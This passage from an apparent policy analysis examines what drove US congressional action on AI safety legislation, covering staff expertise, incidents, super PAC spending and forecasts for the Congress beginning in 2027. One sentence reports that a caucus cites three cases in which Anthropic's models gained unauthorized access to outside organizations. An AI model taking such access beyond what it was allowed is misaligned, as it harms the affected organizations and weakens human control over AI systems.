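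Staff work is most visible in the text of bills. Moran's bill had to define a "dangerous capability" before most members had thought about the subject. Published accounts don't identify who wrote the definition, and Moran began recruiting an AI specialist for his own staff only months later. Lobbyists told Irwin that he was nudging other Republicans toward a stronger position, though Irwin rejects that description.

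Incidents seem to have done more to create urgency. The new caucus cites the OpenAI breach and three cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. The White House also changed course after incidents. In October the administration's Super Intelligence Force asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to set up ways of reporting incidents, which is close to what Moran had proposed in June. The administration may have borrowed the idea from his bill or arrived at it independently, since incident reporting is an obvious response to a series of incidents.

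The effect of money is the hardest to judge. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that attacks by the super PAC Leading the Future had raised Bores from single digits in the polls to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin opposes the super PAC, and he left out the $15 million that Public First spent supporting Bores. Public anger, incidents and money also reinforce each other, since an attack by an AI system can be used effectively in advertisements.

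Trained staff can therefore claim some credit for having bills ready, but there is little evidence so far that they changed votes. It is also too early to judge the $15 million project to build conservative support for safeguards, which began only in July 2026.

### What the next Congress would have to show

The Congress that begins in January 2027 will be a much better test. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects it to pass a law within months requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He thinks Democrats will need to compromise less, that four supportive Republican senators will be easier to find after such a defeat, and that Trump might sign. His forecast depends on Democrats agreeing among themselves. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) doubt that they will, and report that a party insider told them, "There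 is no plan."

If such a law passes, and Republicans helped write it from the start and voted for it before Trump took a position, that would be good evidence in favor of building expertise in both parties. If Democrats write the bill alone and four Republican senators join at the end out of fear, the case for allying with the left will look stronger. A law that only repeats the disclosure rules of California and New York would suggest that bipartisan support is easiest to get for measures that companies already follow.

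If the bill failed, where it stopped would also be informative. If Democrats couldn't agree on a text, additional conservative experts would not have helped. If the bill passed the House and fell two votes short of 60 in the Senate, a few more trusted Republican advisers might have made the difference. A veto would show how much depends on the people around the president. Overriding it would take the votes of 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

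Researchers could test whether trained staff matter by comparing Republican offices that hire an AI specialist in early 2027 with similar offices that don't. They would match members by district, committee and past votes on technology, then count how many co-sponsor binding bills and how many of their amendments survive. They would also need to check whether a member already supported such bills before hiring the specialist, as Moran did, because the specialist couldn't have caused that earlier support.
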